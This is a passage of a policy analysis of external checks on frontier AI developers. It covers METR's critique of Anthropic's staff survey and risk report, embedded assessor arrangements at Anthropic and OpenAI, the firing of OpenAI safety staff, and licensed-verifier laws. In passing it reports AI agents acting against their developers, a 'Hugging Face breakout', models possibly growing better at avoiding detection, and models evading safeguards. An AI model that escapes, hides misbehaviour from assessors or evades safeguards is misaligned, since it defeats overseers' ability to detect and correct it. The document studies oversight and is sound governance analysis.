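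The heading, the follow-ups, the missing answer and the missing word all made the model look less capable, if they had any effect. This doesn't show that Anthropic was aiming for a particular result. A careful team could produce the same pattern by accident, because people naturally check surprising answers harder than expected ones. The case does show how much discretion the company had. It picked the respondents, wrote the question, decided whom to question again and summarised the answers, and the result went from five out of 16 to none.

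### METR's verdict

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty but does not overturn the report's main conclusion, while a critical one would make METR disagree with it. The original review listed five significant issues, four minor ones and no critical ones. Besides the missing answer and the 50% box, the significant issues were:

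- METR doubted that staff could judge accurately how AI affects their own work. It had run randomised trials on AI and programmers' productivity, and these had made it skeptical of such surveys.
- Anthropic had not argued explicitly that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. METR thought that this was likely, but that it needed support.
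- AI could be dangerous well before it automated research completely. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while humans only set the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

The last objection is the most fundamental, because a better survey wouldn't have answered it. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" on whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

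METR accepted the original risk report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it did so because of evidence from outside the report. It called the report's own evidence "inadequate to establish this" and wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely on that evidence alone.

Anthropic privately gave METR some of the other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this helpful but still insufficient. It relied substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science.

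By April, months of uneventful use had provided good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6. But nobody had this evidence in February, when the company decided to release the model, and a developer can only collect it by releasing the model first. If the model had been dangerous, the public would have borne the risk while Anthropic collected the evidence.

### The terms of the review

METR began its official review on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report, and some results from the company's monitoring of its own research pace. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. It delivered the finished review on April 27 and published it in May.

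Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could say if it had done so. Anthropic removed nothing. Because the two organisations were still piloting the process, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, but did not use it. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

A veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, since reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid it. METR had some protection against this because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. The published review is also blunt enough to suggest that METR didn't hold back much.

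The public knows about the flaws in this survey because Anthropic published the first answers, gave METR the questions and let the criticism be published. A developer that kept a worse survey private would not have faced this review. So the case isn't evidence that Anthropic's methods are worse than its competitors', and it can't show how common these problems are. In a separate pilot that began in February 2026, METR examined a different danger, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results.

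METR wrote a second version of its review for a corrected risk report. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had not directly answered and to restore the word "modest". It is unclear whether Anthropic made these changes or has responded publicly to the larger objections.

Anthropic did correct one of its February ratings in August, but for a different danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning the systems contractors use to interact with its models. Anthropic had not asked about these platforms, so no method of combining the answers would have revealed the omission.

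### The next survey

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic published the figures without questioning anyone further, though it said it suspected they would fall after "a clarifying dialogue". METR had sent its list of disagreements about two weeks earlier, but Anthropic did not explain the change.

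Five out of 18 is 28%, slightly below the 31% who had first given a high answer about Opus 4.6. If the surveys were a good measure of ability, the share should have gone up. The wording and the respondents may have differed, and with groups this small, the result could easily depend more on who happened to answer than on the model.

The survey also mattered less by then. Anthropic had redefined the threshold, so that a model would now have to be able to replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. The company based its conclusion that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on its experience of using the model every day. It described this as "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer", based on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and said that the basis for the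 judgment was inherently difficult to show to others.

This replaced a poor survey with an estimate that outsiders can check even less. The Responsible Scaling Officer probably knows more about the model than most of the 18 respondents did. But the officer is also one of the two executives who rule on the company's risk assessments, so the same person supplied the most important estimate and then helped judge it.

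Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, partly because testing new ideas still takes a lot of computing power. Its models had also been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research, after interviewing the people who had made the advances. It said these interviews were its most direct evidence and the hardest to support in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

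By August the margin had narrowed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Whether a significant speedup amounts to a doubling is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic was still making that judgment itself. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not at the time used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

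## Letting outside assessors in while the developer keeps the decision

METR could critique Anthropic's staff survey in detail because Anthropic had shown it the questions. A growing number of researchers want such access to become routine. Their proposals leave the release decision with the developer, provided that outsiders can examine the evidence behind it and tell the public when they disagree.

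In an embedded assessment, the most ambitious version of this idea, outsiders work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its staff, systems and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at the policy institute GovAI, notes that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections. Inspectors in those industries have a legal right to enter, whereas assessors at an AI company depend on an agreement that the company chose to sign.

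### The case for looking inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model remotely, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The Hugging Face breakout happened well before the final version of a model existed, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

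METR reached a similar view in June 2026, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may be safer, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that assessors cannot determine which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Publishing more information would not solve the problem either. Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and that interpreting them takes expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reasons for showing confidential information to a few assessors and letting them publish their conclusions.

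Charnock and colleagues add some practical advantages of having assessors on site. Assessors can follow up a surprising finding at once, and they can start work quickly after an accident because they already know the systems. A company can also guard its secrets better in its own building than over a remote connection. But assessors in the building come across more secrets, sometimes by chance, and they take up staff time.

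All of this explains why outsiders would understand the risks better, but not why the developer would act on what they find. The proposals rely mainly on embarrassment to make it act, because a company that releases a model over a published objection may lose customers and staff, or provoke lawmakers. Those are real deterrents, but the company can still decide that the revenue from the release outweighs them.

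In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) answers "No." When Dario Amodei promised in September to let assessors in, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison does fail on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

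### How the terms have changed

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its write-up. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

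METR's pilot at four companies early in 2026 had a similar limit, since the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Outside assessors' first stays inside the companies were short. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breakout. According to Charnock and colleagues, the assessors at OpenAI could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

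In September, Amodei promised something much larger, an ongoing team with "employee-like access". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar promise on September 12. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings.

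The table compares three of these arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | METR's own assessments of the company's risks | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, at nearly the level of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models and training data, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
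| Limits on publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

### Who picks the assessor and who pays

The developer picks the assessor in all of these arrangements. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Screening people who will see valuable secrets makes sense, but it also means the company with the largest conflict of interest helps judge whether its assessors have one.

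Anthropic now does much more than its written policy requires. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. So Anthropic could presumably end the METR arrangement without violating the policy, though it would have to explain why it had gone back on Amodei's public promise.

A law can require an outside check and still let the developer choose who does it. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, under which large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the law's requirements.

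Payment is less of a problem than one might expect, because some assessors don't take it from developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. METR can do this because it has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will take money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks.

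Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please the developer, but an assessor such as METR still needs the developer's permission to examine internal systems. Companies also give METR free use of their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for assessments. An assessor that expects to ask for more access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody mentions it.

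A developer risks little by inviting a tough assessor when everyone expects the risk to be low. But if the developer suspects that the risk is high, and a release worth billions depends on the assessment, a more lenient assessor becomes much more attractive. The good behaviour of developers and assessors so far is therefore only weak evidence of how they would behave in that situation.

### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's promise

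OpenAI's pilot gives outsiders much less access than Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will at least report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work.

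Von Arx says employees "tell you what you're missing", which seems right. An assessor who sees only the documents on an agreed list is unlikely to find an omission like the contractors' systems that Anthropic overlooked in February, but a contractor's manager might mention it in casual conversation.

Explaining its approach, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were chosen because they matter most for testing important safety claims.

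A narrow scope also fits the plan OpenAI published in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, according to their expertise. Under the November agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. This division lets each group study its own subject in more depth.

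But dividing the work among assessors creates a problem that better access would not solve. Each assessor can check a particular claim, such as whether training rewarded deception. No assessor in the pilot has the job of estimating the total risk of releasing a model, so only OpenAI combines the findings. A developer could honestly report that four respected organisations had checked its work, even though none of them had judged whether the release was safe enough.

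Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI may still keep that promise. Transluce says the two sides intend to do a more complete assessment early in 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

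Transluce's terms fall far short of the standard that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else the assessors request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They also want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to this standard.

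### What assessors may publish

Assessors have to be able to report alarming findings. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR's team publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

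Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from having to answer for one employee's mistaken remark, but it also makes it hard to publish a warning from an employee whose managers disagree. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

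Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because danger from internal use was one of the main arguments for embedding assessors. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board must receive the full report, which softens the restriction somewhat.

Delaying publication can also weaken a finding. The principles that OpenAI published in September give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers give developers time to fix software flaws for the same purpose, because announcing a flaw too early helps attackers. That reason is weaker for a disagreement about the overall level of risk, where there may be nothing to fix. If an assessor thinks a release is too dangerous, a delay of a few weeks could mean that the public learns of the assessor's concern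 after the model is out.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report appeared months after the release, too late to warn the public. An assessor working inside the company all year could object much sooner, but only if the company tells them about a planned release early enough.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what deep access does for the public. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

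The public still learned something new from the report. Anthropic had given a doubling as its example of a speedup that would cross the danger threshold, and its public report in August put the speedup below that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

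METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement accurately described the company's best guess, but it made the margin sound more comfortable than it was. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

The arrangement worked in the sense that an outsider corrected the public's impression, but the correction came about two and a half months after Anthropic's statement, and readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

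When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce takes the dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which is independent of the executives but still part of OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues also recommend taking serious concerns first to a board or similar body, then to a government body if the company's own governance fails to deal with them.

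### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors need employees to explain what they are looking at, and those employees depend on the developer for their jobs. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the three fired employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breakout. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

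OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the breakout. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

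The three denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on October 8. They said they had not leaked concerns about the Astra model to the press or communicated improperly with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked.

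Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the answer may differ among the three cases, since the reasons given to Korbak and Wang are quite different. Even strong supporters of outside assessment would want a company to act against someone who really had mishandled secrets. But OpenAI has not published evidence of such mishandling, and Korbak's account, if true, would worry anyone whose job is to help an assessor.

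The letter warned that the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI continued that work and announced the new agreement with METR less than six weeks later. It is unclear whether the dismissals influenced the restrictions on talking to staff.

A list of approved contacts could protect employees, because they would know in advance which conversations the company permits, but it would not protect an employee who wants to tell an assessor something the company would rather keep quiet. Employees would have stronger protection if the developer promised in its agreement with the assessor not to punish anyone for answering the assessor's questions truthfully, and if someone outside management handled complaints.

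### Assessors without ties to the developer

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so that readers can judge how freely Transluce could operate.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An assessor with shares loses money if a bad report delays a release. A firm that gets most of its revenue from one developer may not survive losing that client, so it has more reason to avoid displeasing the developer than a firm with fifty clients does. A fee that depended on the result would be worse still, since the assessor would be paid to reach a particular answer. METR and Transluce avoid the last two problems by not charging fees.

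Operational dependence is harder to avoid. An assessor who works on the developer's computers, in its offices and with its permission depends on it operationally in the ordinary sense. The condition of operational independence can only sensibly mean that an assessor should be able to carry on with other work if the arrangement ends.

Goodfire is the least like an independent check. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are primarily for them. Mowshowitz describes this as closer to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an outside opinion on whether they are safe enough.

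Rules about money also do not cover friendships. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same if the rules for accountants applied. The National Academies committee also counted favours to friends and colleagues among the interests that can distort a judgment.

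METR has still published blunt criticism of Anthropic, so these ties have not silenced it. They could have subtler effects, such as making it more willing to assume good faith when evidence is missing. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but readers still have to guess how much to discount its conclusions.

Assessors without financial ties to AI developers are hard to find because the best way to learn how a leading AI company works is to work at one, and these companies give staff much of their pay in shares. A strict ban on equity would exclude many of the former employees who understand the systems best. It would also exclude most current staff at other developers, who have an interest in how a rival fares.

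Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, former employees can undo some of these ties by selling their shares once any restrictions on selling end. That could mean giving up future gains for a job that pays far less, and it would not remove old loyalties. A ban also needs to exempt very small holdings, because many people will own a tiny part of the company through a pension or an index fund without giving it any thought.

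Future jobs can create conflicts of interest as well as past ones, because an assessor who hopes to join a developer has a reason to impress it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods mainly to stop assessors from taking trade secrets to a competitor. A cooling-off period that also covered jobs at the assessed company would help keep assessors independent, but it would make the work less attractive to people who already have better-paid options.

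Former employees can be biased against the developer as well as for it. Someone who resigned in protest or was dismissed may be too ready to believe the worst. Excluding all former employees would avoid both kinds of bias, but the remaining assessors would know less and be easier to mislead. A team could instead include both former employees and people with no ties to the developer, and have those without ties write the conclusions. But the developer would still have a say in who was on the team as long as it approved the members.

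### Which of the five choices the developer keeps

In the hypothetical case at the start, adding one estimate of 1% to the pool made the model fail under the median. If that estimate came from an embedded assessor, none of the terms described above would oblige the developer to add it. The developer could release the model based on its own five estimates and let the assessor publish the 1% estimate.

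The developer also keeps most of the control over who the assessors are, because it picks the organisations and, in Transluce's case, approves the individuals. It gives up more control over what they investigate. METR can follow its own questions at Anthropic, and within one training run at OpenAI, while Transluce and Apollo work on narrower subjects that OpenAI has agreed to.

The developer still decides how to combine the estimates and which answers to question or discount, and it can treat an outside warning as sceptically as it likes. Charnock and colleagues would make its response more visible by having it publish which of the assessor's recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports.

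The biggest change is in what the developer publishes. A developer that publishes only the median and omits the highest answer takes a much bigger risk when an outside assessor has seen every answer and is free to mention them. The risk would be smaller if the developer could classify the individual answers as confidential and have the assessor remove them.

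## Giving the choice to licensed verifiers or insurers

Two other proposals would give outsiders a more secure position than embedded assessors have, without leaving the work to a government agency. In one, the government would license private organisations to check developers. In the other, developers would have to insure against the harm their models could do, and the premium would serve as a risk estimate in which the insurer has a financial stake.

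### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, called the first idea "regulatory markets". The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on some risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. A regulator that does not achieve the outcomes can lose its licence.

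AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea from Hadfield to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom then turned Ball's version into a model law. The bills that followed mostly use the term independent verification organisations (IVOs) for these private licensed verifiers.

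One argument for private verifiers is that legislators and agencies understand AI models less well than the companies that build them. A test written into a statute can also be out of date before the law takes effect, while a private verifier could change its tests within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the federal bill, expects industry specialists to have more capacity for the work than the government does. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

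Competition should keep verifiers up to date, since one with slow or clumsy tests would lose clients to a better one. But the clients are the developers, who may also prefer a verifier that is easy to satisfy. Verifiers would then gain clients through leniency as readily as through skill, unless the licensing agency could tell the two apart. Much of the disagreement about licensed verifiers is about whether the agency could do this.

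### Four versions in law

The most ambitious version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still pending there in September. California, Connecticut and Illinois have passed narrower laws. The table compares the bill with these three laws.

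| | FRONTIER Act (federal) | SB 813 (California) | Pilot programme (Connecticut) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Law; the state has until January 2028 to set its criteria | Law; planned to run from July 2027 to June 2030 | Law; audits begin in January 2028 |
| Is a check compulsory? | Yes, for the very largest developers | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
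| Who picks and pays? | The developer picks; the bill leaves rules on funding to an official | The developer may do both | The developer would typically do both | The developer hires the auditor |
| What do they judge? | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The risks of a model, or the controls needed to comply with state law | Whether safeguards reach a level of risk that the verifier proposed | Whether the developer follows its own framework |
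| What does a pass earn? | No shield from lawsuits | Evidence that a court can consider | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Compliance with the law |
| How does a verifier lose its licence? | Bad methods, lost independence, or approval of models that are too risky | Misconduct, conflicts of interest, poor records or poor security | Ineffective checks, lost independence, or harm that exposes a flaw in its methods | There is no licence |

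The FRONTIER Act's rules on verifiers cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, including of models the developer uses only internally. The developer would have to provide unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill. At least every six months, the verifier would report simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was enough.

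This verifier has to judge the risk itself. The bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, but sets no numerical limit on the risk. In the invented case from the start, one expert put the risk at 2%, twenty times the developer's limit. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the expected cost is $2 billion. A verifier that accepted the expert's estimate could still pass the model if the verifier expected more than $2 billion in benefits. The decision would therefore depend on a forecast of the benefits as well as the risk estimate, and developers could try to influence both.

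The developer would still choose the verifier, but the verifier would take over several of the five choices. Its licence application must set out the tests, measures and methods it plans to use, and the Under Secretary must find all of them adequate. The developer would publish the report and could redact it, but officials could read the full version and challenge excessive redactions.

The verifier also could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer could also be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or not responding to a report. The bill's list of violations does not include rejecting the verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

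An early version of California's SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave a certified developer immunity from civil lawsuits over harm that its model caused. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill gave the developer only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Appropriations Committee shelved the bill that month and that the Senate revived it in January 2026.

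Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, although AI Frontiers wrote that the bill had failed. The law does not include the promised legal shield. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The scheme is voluntary. A company may pay the verifier that assesses it at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill the same day to create a state registry of AI auditors.

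The weaker reward probably makes the scheme safer. A developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier if a certificate could save it billions of dollars in damages, but less reason if a jury can disregard the certificate. The weaker reward may also attract few developers, since participation is voluntary.

In Connecticut, the verifier helps set the standard. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) explains that applicants must propose their own definition of acceptable risk, with measures and targets for each danger they plan to check. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five applicants. Legislators later moved the pilot into another bill, which became law. The office's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes that bill's provisions as "substantially similar".

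Unless the department required a common standard, two Connecticut verifiers could apply different tolerance limits to the same danger, and a developer could choose the verifier with the higher limit without anyone breaking a rule. The SB 5 version does restrict the legal benefit of certification. A company can use its certificate in court only against private claims for injury or property damage, and only for the specific harms the verifier checked. It can't use the certificate against the attorney general, and it can't use it at all if it behaved recklessly or misled its verifier.

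Illinois requires something closer to an ordinary audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the rule applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether companies meet "their own standards". A developer could therefore pass by setting low standards and meeting them. New York dropped a similar requirement from its law after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

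Even this modest audit is new. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring it. But the audit may never begin, because the FRONTIER Act, if passed, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the laws the bill targets. The bill includes its own compliance audit, which would cover a wider group of developers than those who would need a verifier.

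### Shopping for a lenient verifier

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes the developer typically selects and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. The developer's choice can cause problems even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five licensed verifiers privately hold the five estimates from the invented case, and the developer needs one of them to put the risk below 0.1%. Three of them do, so the developer can hire any of those three and pass over the verifier who believes the risk is 2%. One low estimate is enough to meet the requirement, which is the reverse of a worst-case rule.

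Over time, strict verifiers would lose business and have to relax their standards or close. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from credit ratings. The danger may be greater in AI because very few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds, so a verifier could easily depend on one of them for most of its income.

To get a licence under the bill, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding. For the separate compliance audit, the bill itself bans fees that depend on the result and bans either side from having a financial interest in the other. The section on licensed verifiers contains neither ban, so whether similar bans apply to verifiers would depend on the Under Secretary's rules. The section also has no rule against replacing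 a verifier after a critical report.

Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception sensibly gives verifiers a reason to put their worries in writing. Connecticut can withdraw its approval of a verifier if a verified model causes harm that reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

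The Connecticut rule applies only after harm has happened, and a rare catastrophe might not happen for decades. The federal rule could apply sooner, but only if the Under Secretary decided that an approved model's risks outweighed its benefits. The government would need its own risk estimate to decide this, and the main argument for private verifiers was that the government is badly placed to make one. The bill would let expert panels advise on revoking licences, which helps, but someone would have to choose the panel.

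A regulator may also hesitate to close a verifier if developers are legally required to use one and only two or three exist. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers may cause the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would at least require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

Regular checks on verifiers' work could catch leniency before a disaster exposes it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding. If a second verifier repeated the work and reached a much higher risk estimate, officials would have reason to look closely at the first verifier's work. The second estimate would be more persuasive if the government chose who produced it. Officials could also check a verifier's forecasts of smaller failures, such as a model evading its safeguards, because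 these happen often enough to show which verifiers are usually wrong. Good forecasts of small failures would still be only indirect evidence about a verifier's forecasts of large ones.

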